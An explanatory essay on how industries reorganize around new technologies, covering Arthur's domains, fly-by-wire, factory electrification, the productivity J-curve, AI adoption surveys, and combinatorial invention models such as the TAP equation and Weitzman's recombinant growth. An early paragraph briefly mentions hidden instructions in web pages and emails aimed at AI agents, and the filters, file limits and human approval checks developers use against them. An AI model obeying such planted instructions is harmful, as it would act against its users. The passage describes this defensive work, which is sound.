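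Chip packaging is a clearer case of a bottleneck that directed engineers' work. An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data unless its memory is very close and very fast. Manufacturers therefore stack memory chips and mount the stacks beside the processor on a thin layer of silicon, which can hold far more connections than a circuit board. In 2023 the chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, said the company was short of capacity for this packaging rather than of chips. TSMC has since expanded its packaging plants, and chip makers have been developing larger packages that hold more memory.

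AI systems also create demand for security tools. To guard agents against hidden instructions in web pages and emails, developers add filters that scan incoming text, software that limits which files an agent can open, and checks that require a person's approval before the agent sends money or deletes data. Many of the filters are AI models too, so running them takes more chips and electricity.

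## Technology families and how industries reorganize around them

Car makers who put a small computer in the engine to control the fuel also needed programmers, new test equipment and circuits that could survive heat and vibration. They had begun to use a whole domain, digital electronics, with its own components, practices and knowledge. Steam power and genetic engineering are also domains. A domain is a toolkit for many purposes, unlike a single technology, which has a particular purpose such as measuring air pressure.

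In Arthur's account, engineers begin a design by choosing a domain. Alan Dix, a computer scientist who reviewed the book, highlights Arthur's comparison of a domain to a language. Working in a domain, like speaking a language, takes a lot of practical skill as well as knowledge of the vocabulary. In *The Evolution of Technology*, a strategy+business interview, Arthur gives the example of Akron, Ohio. The tyre companies left in the 1980s, but people there still knew how to work with polymers and went on to develop new uses for them.

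### Flying by wire

Redomaining means doing an existing task with components from a different domain. Film-makers did this in the 1980s when they began producing special effects on computers. Aircraft designers also redomained flight controls.

In older aircraft, the pilot's stick pulls cables that run over pulleys to hinged surfaces on the wings and tail. In large, fast aircraft, the air pushes too hard for a pilot to move these surfaces, so designers added hydraulic pistons and used the cables to work the valves. A digital system, or fly-by-wire, replaces the cables:

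1. Sensors measure the position of the stick and the movement of the aircraft.
2. A computer calculates how far each surface should turn.
3. An electrical signal opens the valve of the piston that turns it.

In fly-by-wire aircraft, hydraulics still move the control surfaces, so only the signalling has changed domain, from mechanical to electronic. In 1972 NASA flew a modified fighter with a digital fly-by-wire system and no mechanical backup, using a computer designed for the Apollo spacecraft. The Airbus A320 brought digital fly-by-wire to airliners in 1988.

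The computer that replaced the cables can also correct an aircraft's movements many times a second, so designers can give a fighter an unstable but agile shape that no pilot could control unaided. On the A320, the computer normally limits the pilot's commands so that pulling back too hard doesn't stall the aircraft. But software mistakes were a new way for the controls to fail, so Airbus used two types of computer and had separate teams program them, which made it unlikely that one mistake would disable both.

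### The life of a domain

In Arthur's account, a domain forms around a newly understood effect or a technology that makes others possible, and nobody invents the whole of it. Its early products are crude, and investors often rush in before it has achieved much. It then matures and spreads through the economy. Eventually it produces few new ideas, although people may go on using it for a long time.

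Genetic engineering formed in the early 1970s around enzymes that cut and join DNA. When Genentech went public in 1980, its share price more than doubled within an hour, two years before regulators approved the first drug made by genetic engineering. Canal technology is in a late stage, though ships still use the Suez and Panama canals.

Aronson (2010) points out in *W. Brian Arthur, The Nature of Technology* that domains don't always follow this order. For example, electronics based on vacuum tubes was maturing when the transistor gave it a new start. The stages are therefore easier to recognize in hindsight than to use in a forecast.

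Arthur says that industries encounter a domain, or family of technologies, choose what they want from it and combine it with their own procedures. Economists usually say instead that an industry adopts a technology, as if it bought a better machine and carried on as before. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 138*, Arthur gives the example of banks around 1970, which combined their bookkeeping with the new computers and created computerized banking. If he is right, the number of companies that have bought a technology is a poor guide to how much it has changed them.

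### Why electric motors took decades to pay off

The best-documented case of an industry reorganizing around a new technology is American factories' adoption of the electric motor. The economic historian Paul David made it famous in 1990, when he used it to suggest why computers had done so little to raise measured productivity.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceilings. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath them. The shafts turned all day, even if few machines were in use. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes three ways in which factories used motors instead:

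| System | Arrangement | When |
|---|---|---|
| Electric line shaft | A motor turns the old shafts | From the 1880s |
| Group drive | Each motor turns a short shaft for a group of machines | From the 1890s |
| Unit drive | Each machine has its own motor | Widespread only in the 1920s |

Cheaper power was a small part of the benefit. Energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, and group drive typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal. Even at the top of both ranges, that reduced total costs by only

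0.25 × 3% = 0.75%

The larger gains came from rearranging the factory. With unit drive, managers could place machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled less. Without shafts overhead, they could also use cranes to move heavy pieces. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area. In 1901 an engineering professor reported that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 per cent with the same space, machines and workers. He had collected these figures from enthusiasts, so they were probably above average.

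National figures show how long it took for such gains to become common. In this table, productivity in 1899 is set to 100:

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Electricity's share rose by about as much in the 1910s as in the 1920s. Yet output per hour rose by only 12 per cent in the 1910s and by 72 per cent in the 1920s, so motors alone can't explain the difference.

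David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. Their owners had little reason to scrap them and often added motors to the existing shafts instead. In the 1920s companies invested heavily in new plants, many of them single-storey, and designed them for unit drive. By then they could also buy cheap electricity from large utilities rather than generate their own.

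Factories and motors also had to adapt to each other. Toolmakers had built their machines for belts and had to redesign them for motors. The cheapest and simplest motors ran on alternating current, but engineers couldn't easily vary the speed of these motors. This mattered less once manufacturers switched to specialized machines that needed only a narrow range of speeds. Arthur's idea that industries encounter a new technology fits this history better than the idea that they simply adopt it.

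Electricity was only one cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to prices than a decade before, which gave employers a strong reason to save labour. British factories electrified too, but their annual productivity growth, measured against both labour and capital, rose only from 0.6 to 1.9 per cent, while the American rate rose from under 1 per cent to over 5 per cent.

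Data on individual factories can separate some of these causes. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Mills that electrified raised output per worker by 10 per cent relative to mills that didn't, and the gain was still 9 per cent after allowing for labour, machinery and power. Damron found no sign that the electrified mills ran more night shifts or made better cloth, which leaves reorganization as a likely explanation.

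Mills that used only electricity also did better than those that combined it with steam or water power. But this comparison doesn't correct for lasting differences between mills, and the all-electric mills may have been newer or better run. The records also don't show where the machines stood, so the evidence for reorganization is indirect.

### General-purpose technologies and the J-curve

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses in many industries and leads those industries to innovate. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who developed the concept in the 1990s, argued that improvements in such a technology make research more productive in the industries that use it. Better motors made it more worthwhile to redesign lathes, for example, and better lathes increased the demand for motors. But each side receives only part of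 the benefit of its work, so both may invest too little.

Arthur's account doesn't predict underinvestment. It also doesn't imply that productivity growth will speed up in many industries at about the same time, which economists would expect from a general-purpose technology. In the 1920s, productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of US manufacturing industries.

Economists disagree about whether productivity growth slows before it surges. *General purpose technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) found that US productivity growth tended to be lower during electrification and the spread of information technology than at other times. A slowdown was inevitable in early mathematical models but isn't in later ones, so whether growth slows is weak evidence of whether a technology is general-purpose.

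Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson made a more specific prediction, the productivity J-curve. Suppose a factory has 100 workers and assigns ten of them to redesign it:

| Stage | Workers making goods | Workers on the redesign | Goods made | Goods per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| During | 90 | 10 | 900 | 9 |
| After | 100 | 0 | 1,200 | 12 |

Statisticians count the goods but usually not the new design, so measured productivity falls during the redesign even though ten workers are making something valuable. Later it rises sharply, partly because they don't count the design as capital. On a graph, the fall and rise look like a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting such investments related to computer hardware and software would have put US productivity 15.9 per cent above the official figure at the end of 2017.

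Arthur says that companies and technologies will change each other, but he doesn't say when the gains will appear in the statistics. The J-curve predicts that the statistics will show a loss before a gain, although during the loss a successful investment can look exactly like a failed one.

### How far companies have reorganized around AI

On his website, Arthur gives AI as an example of a technology that the economy encounters. AI looks like a domain because it has shared components, such as trained models, and its own practices, such as testing a model on examples that weren't in its training data. It could also count as a branch of digital electronics.

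Estimates of the share of companies using AI vary widely between surveys. The US Census Bureau found that the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 9 per cent in mid-2025. Many of these businesses are very small. In early 2026, Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported the results of a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the executives' companies used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

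Fewer companies have redesigned their work around AI than have adopted it. In a McKinsey survey published in March 2025, 21 per cent of respondents whose organizations used generative AI said their organizations had fundamentally redesigned at least some workflows. A Deloitte survey published in early 2026 found that 30 per cent of organizations were redesigning key processes around AI, while 37 per cent used it with little or no change. Both consultancies sell advice on such redesigns, and executives may exaggerate what they have changed, so the true redesign figures could be lower.

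AI can bring gains without any redesign. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom received an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant did the same job as before but resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour. Gains across a whole workforce can be much smaller. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official records. Those who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their working time on average, with no clear effect on earnings or hours.

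The clearest sign of a J-curve comes from US factories. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found in census data for 2017 and 2021 that industrial AI, such as systems for inspecting products, reduced productivity at first, especially in older companies. Companies that had adopted it before 2017 later grew faster, but this growth could be measured only in those that survived. The data predate the widespread use of chatbots.

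US labour productivity rose by more than 2 per cent in 2025, compared with an average of about 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019. Many things affect this figure, so it can't show how much AI contributed. Most of the company studies also cover AI systems much less capable than those of late 2026.

Companies have started using AI much faster than factories started using electricity. The share of North Carolina cotton mills with electric power rose from 5 to 83 per cent over 21 years, whereas 70 per cent of companies in the executives' survey were using AI little more than three years after the release of ChatGPT. Employees can try a chatbot in a web browser, but a mill had to buy motors and get a power supply.

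It is less clear that companies are reorganizing faster. They can change software without building a new factory, but they also have to decide who checks an AI system's work and who is responsible for its mistakes. The surveys of workflows have no counterpart from the 1920s, so we can't compare the two periods directly. David and Wright's caution about computers also applies to AI. They warned against using the history of electricity to predict when the benefits of computers would appear, because the outcome depends on later decisions by companies and governments.

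### Where a domain begins and ends

Domains have no sharp edges, and people usually name them after they have formed. Fly-by-wire, for example, belongs to both hydraulics and digital electronics. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the electrification era from 1894, although factories had probably been using electric motors since 1883. It is also unclear which technologies count as general-purpose. David and Wright worried that lists of them had become too long, running from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet. If economists can draw a domain's boundaries after the fact, they can attribute almost any surge in productivity to a new domain.

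Researchers can look for families of technologies in data instead of relying on hindsight. Péter Érdi and colleagues grouped US patents by the kinds of later patents that cited them. Using citations up to 1991, they found a cluster that overlapped strongly with a fabrics class that the patent office created in 1997. Researchers can sometimes detect a family, then, before officials name it. But this was a single example, chosen after the new class existed, and the number of clusters depends on how similar patents must be to count as a group. Patents also leave out much of what makes a family of technologies useful, such as the skills of its engineers and the layout of the factories that use it.

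## The adjacent possible and models of explosive growth in inventions

If new technologies can become parts of later ones, the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of technologies. Ten components can form 45 pairs, and 20 can form 190. Stuart Kauffman and several co-authors expressed this idea in an equation whose solutions stay almost flat for a long time and then rise steeply. They think it explains why world income per person barely grew for thousands of years and then began rising rapidly around 1800.

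### One step from what exists

Each new thing enlarges what Kauffman calls the adjacent possible, the set of things one step away from what exists now. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of online video sharing, which wasn't possible when internet connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second. At that speed, a ten-megabyte clip would have taken more than an hour and a half to download.

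It is hard to say how much change counts as one step into the adjacent possible. In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, Mike Steel, Wim Hordijk and Kauffman place the space shuttle in the adjacent possible of the early twentieth century, when Robert Goddard was working on rockets. But the shuttle also needed digital computers, which nobody had built yet. If one step can be that large, almost any invention was one step away at some point before it appeared.

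Like Dew and colleagues, Kauffman thinks that nobody can list all the possible uses of a thing. In *Is There a Fourth Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (Kauffman, 2022), he notes that an engine block can be used as a paperweight and that its sharp corners can crack coconuts. Knowing the first use doesn't let anyone deduce the second. He concludes that no mathematics based on set theory can deduce how life will evolve, because such mathematics would have to start from a list of possibilities. The example doesn't quite support this, since someone who knew the block's weight and shape could work out both uses.

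Kauffman's equation counts things without specifying what they are, so it doesn't need a list of the possibilities. But it does need a success rate for combinations. Nobody can calculate that rate from the possibilities because nobody can list them, so modellers have to assume it or fit it to data.

### The TAP equation

The equation gives the number of things at the next step:

M(t+1) = M(t)(1 − μ) + Σ α(i) × C(M(t), i)

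- M(t) is the number of things at step t.
- μ is the share of things lost at each step, for example because they become obsolete.
- i is the number of things in a combination.
- C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i things from M(t).
- α(i) is the share of those combinations that produce something new.
- Σ means adding up the results for every size of combination, from two things to all of them.

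Four things, for example, make six pairs, four sets of three and one set of four, or 11 combinations. In general, M things make 2^M − M − 1. If every combination succeeds and nothing is ever lost, the equation reduces to M(t+1) = 2^M(t) − 1. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, start this case with two things and get

2, 3, 7, 127, about 10³⁸

The next number would have more than 10³⁷ digits. Some of this growth is double counting, because the equation counts the same combinations again at every step. Even without the repeats, the sequence grows from 2 to 3, 6, 59 and then about 6 × 10¹⁷.

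A lower success rate produces the plateau. If α is 0.01 for combinations of every size, a count that starts at 2 takes just over 50 steps to reach 3 and about 16 more to reach 4, but it passes ten billion at step 85. Each new thing at least doubles the number of combinations, because it can take the place of something else in any of them, so the wait for the next thing at least halves.

| Success rate (α) | Steps until the count passes ten billion |
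|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 85 |
| 0.0001 | 7,800 |

When α is small, the wait is inversely proportional to it, so a low success rate delays the explosion but can't prevent it. Losses can. The count shrinks if losses exceed additions, and with two things and an α of 0.01 the two are equal when

μ = 0.01 × (2² − 2 − 1) / 2 = 0.005

The count falls to zero if μ is higher than this and eventually explodes if μ is even slightly lower. Cortês and colleagues found that a μ of 0.004999 delays the explosion from step 85 to step 686. They consider this a short delay for such fine tuning, although an eightfold delay would matter a great deal in human history.

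The equation also produces fractions of a thing, such as 2.01 tools. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman avoided this with a random version in which each combination has a small chance of producing one new item. They proved that every run ends in explosion or extinction. In ten simulations that started with ten items and lost about 1 per cent of their items per step, seven exploded and three died out. Runs that reached about 100 items exploded soon afterwards.

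In another variant, people mostly improve single things and only rarely combine them. Cortês and colleagues assume that single things give rise to new ones at a rate of 1 per cent per step and that one combination in a million succeeds. Starting from 2, the count grows by about 1 per cent per step and reaches 10 after about 160 steps, by which point combinations have raised the growth rate only to 1.01 per cent. It explodes at around step 210. Someone watching only the total would have no warning, though a separate count of combinations would show their contribution roughly doubling with each new thing.

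### Fitting the equation to history

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, put a version of the equation into a standard model of economic output:

output = M × capital^(1/3) × population^(2/3)

Here M is the number of kinds of goods. People can modify one good or successfully combine up to four. With suitable parameters, the model roughly reproduces world output from AD 1 to 2015, including the long flat stretch and the sudden rise. Koppl and colleagues conclude that the Industrial Revolution needed no special cause, such as Protestantism or British institutions. In their view, people had been tinkering in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and a takeoff was certain to come eventually.

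The fit is less impressive than it looks, because Koppl and colleagues used historical population estimates as an input to the model. Those estimates rise about 43-fold over the period. Capital in the model eventually grows in proportion to output, so the rise in population would increase output about 43-fold even if nobody invented anything, and the equation has to explain only the growth beyond that.

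The number of goods isn't realistic either. The model starts with 50 or 88 kinds in AD 1, but Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman estimate that people had perhaps thousands of kinds of tools 3,000 years earlier. Nobody knows the true numbers, as ProSocial World's *Technological Evolution and the Inevitability of the Anthropocene* (2025) acknowledges, so nobody can test the equation directly against a count of goods.

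The economist Arthur Diamond calls the equation a curve-fitting exercise. In *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* (Diamond, 2026), he argues that the limit of four components is there to produce the plateau, and the arithmetic supports him. Without the limit, fifty goods make about 10¹⁵ combinations. If the model's formula for success rates applied to all of them, the model would add about 30 million goods in the first step. Diamond also objects that even a pencil has five components (wood, paint, graphite, a brass band and an eraser), but this objection is weak because people can build a pencil in stages.

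*Explaining Technology* (Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues, 2023) also compares the equation with US patents filed between 1835 and 2010. A patent's descendants are the later patents that cite it, the patents that cite those, and so on. Most patents have few descendants and a few have very many, in a pattern close to a power law with an exponent of 1.30. According to ProSocial World, simulations of the equation gave exponents from 1.10 to 1.35, depending on the parameters. Because the parameters can be adjusted, the match is weak evidence for the equation. Diamond adds that patent examiners, rather than inventors, supply about 40 per cent of citations, so a citation doesn't always show what an inventor built on.

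Much simpler curves also fit the history of income. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, report that an extremely simple model accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation in world population and output from AD 1 to 1973. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fit both with hyperbolas:

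population ∝ 1 / (T − t)

output ∝ 1 / (T − t)²

T is the date at which each curve becomes infinite. Each time the time remaining until T halves, population doubles and output quadruples. Bellina and colleagues derive these curves from simplified versions of the TAP equation, but the population curve is based on pairs of people, not pairs of inventions. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman acknowledge another explanation for the income curve, in which growth was slow until outside changes such as mass production and international transport raised its rate over a century or two. The shape of the curve isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

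A model of explosive growth also can't give a reliable date for the explosion. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and calculated, partly as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. But population growth has been slowing since about 1970. The date also depends heavily on when the data end. Bellina and colleagues note that Charlemagne, using figures up to the year 800, would have expected infinite population in about 300 years, and Napoleon in about 30.

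### Novelty without an explosion

The adjacent possible can keep expanding while new things appear more and more slowly. Tria and colleagues showed this with an urn of coloured balls, in which each colour stands for something a person could encounter, such as a song or a word:

1. Draw a ball at random and record its colour.
2. Put it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour.
3. If nobody has drawn that colour before, also add ν + 1 balls, each in a brand new colour.

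The extra copies make familiar things more likely to come up again, while the new colours represent the possibilities that a novelty opens. If ν is smaller than ρ, the number of different colours drawn after N draws grows roughly as

N^(ν/ρ)

For example, if ν is 1 and ρ is 2, doubling the number of colours takes four times as many draws. If ν is larger than ρ, the number of colours grows in proportion to the number of draws, but never faster.

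Tria and colleagues found the slowing pattern in the words of texts, songs played online, edits to Wikipedia pages and tags attached to files. Related novelties also occurred closer together than in randomly shuffled versions of the data, as expected if one leads to another. The expanding supply of colours matters, because *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws* (2018) shows that a large but fixed set of possibilities doesn't reproduce the data. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) describes an older urn model that doesn't reproduce them either, since one novelty doesn't lead to others and the number of colours grows only logarithmically.

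The urn model and the TAP equation give opposite results mainly because of how many attempts they allow. People draw one ball at a time from the urn, however many colours it contains, whereas in the TAP equation every combination can succeed at every step. The urn model measures time in draws, so novelties per year could increase if people made more draws each year. Playing an unfamiliar song is also much easier than inventing something, and Tria and colleagues deliberately left out how people make new things.

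Which things are worth having also changes as the stock grows. Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, studied 56,498 recipes that use 381 ingredients. A kitchen with a third of the ingredients can make only 597 of the recipes, because a dish is impossible if even one ingredient is missing. Recipes with many ingredients suffer most, so cocoa is more useful than cayenne in the small kitchen and less useful in the full one:

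| | Cocoa | Cayenne |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes in the full kitchen | 4,801 | 7,950 |
| Average ingredients per recipe | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| Recipes in the small kitchen | About 86 | About 40 |

More generally, the number of possible products with s components that include a given component grows as the stock of components to the power s − 1. Tripling the stock triples the number of two-component products but multiplies the number of five-component products by 81. A cook who always buys the ingredient that adds the most recipes now can at first make twice as many recipes as a cook who plans ahead, but later the planner can make twice as many as the short-sighted cook. Among 993 software development tools, the short-sighted strategy was ahead about tenfold early on, but planning ahead again did better later. When the components were letters and the products were words, the two strategies hardly differed.

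Combination can add new products very quickly: going from the small kitchen to the full one triples the number of ingredients but multiplies the number of recipes by about 95. This growth can't continue forever, because the list of recipes is fixed and a finished dish never becomes an ingredient. Bellina and colleagues found something similar in US patents. The number of technology codes that patents draw on grew linearly until about 1980, while the number of patents has grown roughly exponentially since 1900, which is fast but never becomes infinite at a finite date. In Bellina and colleagues' model, inventors combine codes to make patents, but patents don't become new codes.

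Even if inventions do become components, engineers may stop using old ones. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, tested two kinds of ageing. If old inventions fade from use slowly, the number of inventions explodes only if

k > 1 / (1 − γ)

where k is the number of inventions in each combination and γ, which is below 1, measures how fast they fade. With γ at 0.5, inventors have to combine more than two at a time. If inventions fade exponentially, growth eventually settles into a straight line. Suppose, for example, that inventors can use only the latest 1,000 inventions. They always have 499,500 pairs to choose from, however many inventions came before. Real technologies age in both ways. Vacuum tubes have largely disappeared from computers, but engineers still use wheels and screws.

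Shortages can also stop the explosion. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version in which the number of inventors limits how many inventions people can make and test, but leave it for later work. Andrecut (2023), in *Reaction Diffusion TAP*, adds resources that invention uses up. If the resources recover quickly, the number of things stays low, jumps and then levels off. If they recover more slowly, it rises and falls repeatedly or collapses. Andrecut also builds in a maximum number of things, so the levelling off is partly an assumption. A curve that later levels off can look just like the TAP curve until then, so we can't tell from a good fit to past data which curve we are on.

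### A fixed rate of success

The TAP equation produces explosive growth because it turns a fixed share of all combinations into new things without accounting for the time or money needed to try them. With 100 things there are about 3.9 million sets of four, and with 1,000 there are about 41 billion. To find the same share of useful sets in the same time, people would have to try more than 10,000 times as many.

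Suppose instead that inventors can try only 1,000 combinations a year and that one in 100 works. They make ten inventions a year whether they have 100 things to combine or a million, so growth is no longer explosive. It becomes explosive again only if the number of trials rises fast enough as the stock of inventions grows, or if inventors get much better at choosing what to try. Both can happen, since richer societies can support more inventors, and Whittle considered only a handful of engines before he settled on the jet. But the equation doesn't explain either change. It doesn't include population, and in Koppl and colleagues' model people produce goods without affecting how fast they invent new ones.

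Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman say the α values reflect how hard it is to find and test useful combinations as the number of goods increases. But α falls only with the size of a combination, so a given pair is as likely to succeed when there are a million other things to try as when there are ten. Economists have built growth models that include the resources needed to test ideas, and those resources also matter for whether AI could set off an explosion of inventions.

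A fixed success rate also leaves out laws and institutions. *Institutional diversity and innovative recombination*, a response to the 2023 book, argues that they affect how much people recombine and which combinations they make. Koppl and colleagues had already considered the objection that rulers discourage invention by seizing what others make. They argued that this only lowers the success rate, and that even a very low rate eventually leads to a takeoff.

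That answer depends on ignoring losses, since three of the ten simulations with losses died out. It also explains little about timing. In the model, halving the success rate doubles the wait for a takeoff, so one that came 1,800 years after AD 1 would have come after 3,600. Property rights, schools or trade could have moved the Industrial Revolution by centuries. And because the model treats the world as a whole, it can't explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain.

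## Economic growth models in which new ideas combine old ones

In economists' models of recombinant growth, new ideas come from combining old ones. Unlike in the TAP equation, trying the combinations takes money or researchers.

Paul Romer, who likened ideas to recipes, did the best-known arithmetic. He pointed out that the ingredients of a child's chemistry set can make more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. His example in Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth* is a mixture of copper, yttrium, barium and oxygen. Chemists found that it was a superconductor at far higher temperatures than anyone had thought possible. To show how much might be left to discover, he counted the ways to choose four elements from about a hundred:

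100 × 99 × 98 × 97 ≈ 94 million

This counts each set of four elements 24 times, once for every order, so there are about 3.9 million distinct sets. But chemists can also vary the proportions. If a mixture contains from one to ten parts of each element, and the smallest amount is always one part, each set can be mixed in 3,439 ways. That makes about 13.5 billion recipes, and testing them all at 1,000 a day would take about 37,000 years.

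Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, repeats a story about one of Romer's early seminars. The economist George Akerlof supposedly agreed that the number of combinations was huge, but asked, "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!" If most combinations are useless, growth depends less on how many exist than on how people find the good ones.

### More pairs than anyone can test

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to plant breeding, in which a research station crosses existing varieties to get new ones. In his model, researchers combine ideas in pairs and test only the pairs they haven't tried before. Suppose the stock of ideas has just grown from 200 to 210. The number of new pairs is

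(210 × 209) / 2 − (200 × 199) / 2 = 2,045

Suppose a stock of 200 ideas grows to 210, and one in 100 of the new pairs yields another idea. Researchers then gain about 20 ideas in the next round, 44 in the second and 111 in the third, and the stock's growth rate rises from 5 to about 40 per cent. So a fixed success rate can produce explosive growth even without the repeated counting in the TAP equation. At the same success rate, though, a small stock barely grows. Going from 20 ideas to 21 adds only 20 pairs, which yield 0.2 of an idea on average, and later rounds yield even less.

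Weitzman then made success depend on resources. Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, gives the equation as

new ideas = H × π(J/H)

where H is the number of new pairs, J is the amount spent on research and π is the chance that a pair works. This chance is zero if nobody spends anything, and it rises with spending per pair, but by less and less. A simple formula with these properties is π = J / (J + H), which gives:

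| New pairs | New ideas from 100 units of research | New ideas from 200 units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 167 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 200 |

Doubling the research adds few new ideas when there are few pairs of existing ideas to combine. When there are very many pairs, doubling the research doubles the number of new ideas, and having more pairs adds almost none.

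The same happens with any formula for π that has a finite slope at zero. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of ideas, whereas output, which pays for research, can't outgrow ideas in the long run. Spending per pair therefore shrinks towards zero. For very small amounts, π is close to its slope at zero, π′(0), times the amount, so

new ideas ≈ H × π′(0) × J/H = π′(0) × J

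Only research spending matters, because the number of pairs of ideas cancels out. If a society spends a constant share of its output on research, ideas and output end up growing at the same steady rate, which depends on the shares of output that go to research and to capital. If capital has a weight of one-third in production and ideas two-thirds, doubling the research share multiplies the long-run growth rate by 2^(2/3), an increase of about 59 per cent.

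The finite slope is a strong assumption because it means that a new idea costs at least 1/π′(0), however many pairs researchers can choose from. If the chance of success were proportional to the square root of J/H instead, the number of new ideas would be proportional to the square root of J × H, and extra pairs would always increase it. Weitzman's limit therefore requires that a wider choice of pairs eventually stops making ideas cheaper.

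In *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, Tsur and Zemel (2006) let society choose how much to spend on research, and growth is then no longer guaranteed. If an economy starts with too little capital, research may never be worth paying for, and the economy stagnates however many untried pairs of ideas it has. In their model, a larger workforce also permanently raises the growth rate, because everyone can use the same ideas. This is hard to reconcile with the twentieth century, when the American workforce grew several-fold but income per person kept growing at a fairly stable rate.

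### The best of many recipes

In Weitzman's model, all useful ideas count equally. In 1997 the economist Samuel Kortum instead treated the quality of each idea as a random draw and assumed that people use only the best one. Jones combined this approach with Weitzman's.

After K draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K. Weather records work the same way: without trends or seasons, the chance that today is the hottest day after K earlier ones is also about 1/K. The best draw, Z, therefore tends to be near the point where

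chance of a draw above Z = 1/K

How fast Z rises depends on how rare very good draws are. Kortum assumed a Pareto distribution, in which extreme values are fairly common and the chance of exceeding x is x^(−β). The best of K draws is then about K^(1/β). If β is 2, for example, quadrupling the number of draws always doubles the best one. If the number of draws grows steadily with the number of researchers, productivity also grows steadily.

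But in many familiar distributions extreme values are much rarer. In the simplest version of the exponential distribution, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), so

e^(−Z) = 1/K, or Z = ln K

Quadrupling the number of draws now adds about 1.4 to Z, whether Z is 5 or 500. Productivity still rises, but its percentage growth rate falls toward zero.

Combinations can restore steady growth. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes and

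Z = ln(2^N) ≈ 0.69 × N

Going from 10 to 20 ingredients raises the number of recipes from 1,024 to 1,048,576 and doubles Z from 6.9 to 13.9. (The average best draw is slightly higher than Z in both cases, so it rises by 92 per cent.) Doubling Z again takes 40 ingredients and about a trillion recipes. In the long run, output per person grows as fast as N.

N grows at a steady percentage rate only because the number of researchers does. Suppose instead that a fixed number of researchers add one ingredient a year, which means evaluating every recipe that contains it. They need ten years to go from 10 ingredients to 20, and another 20 years to reach 40. The number of recipes doubles every year, yet productivity growth keeps slowing down. In the full model,

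growth rate of N = λ × growth rate of researchers / (1 − φ)

where λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and φ is positive if earlier research makes later research easier. With λ at 1, φ at 0.5 and 1 per cent more researchers each year, N grows by 2 per cent a year. In *Growth and Ideas* (2004), Jones had already stressed that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. This is why the total number of researchers matters, and not just their share of the population.

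Jones no longer needs Kortum's Pareto distribution, but not every distribution will do. If N grows at a constant percentage rate, the results are:

| Distribution of quality | Effect of doubling the ingredients | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | The best recipe becomes about twice as good | Steady, as fast as N |
| Normal | It becomes about 1.4 times as good | Steady, half as fast as N |
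| Gompertz, with even rarer extremes | It improves by a fixed amount | Fades towards zero |
| Lognormal, with more common extremes | It improves by a larger and larger factor | Accelerates without limit |

The quality of recipes should be roughly normally distributed if it is the sum of many small effects, and roughly lognormally distributed if the effects multiply each other. Whether growth is steady or explosive could therefore depend on how effects combine in recipes that nobody has tried.

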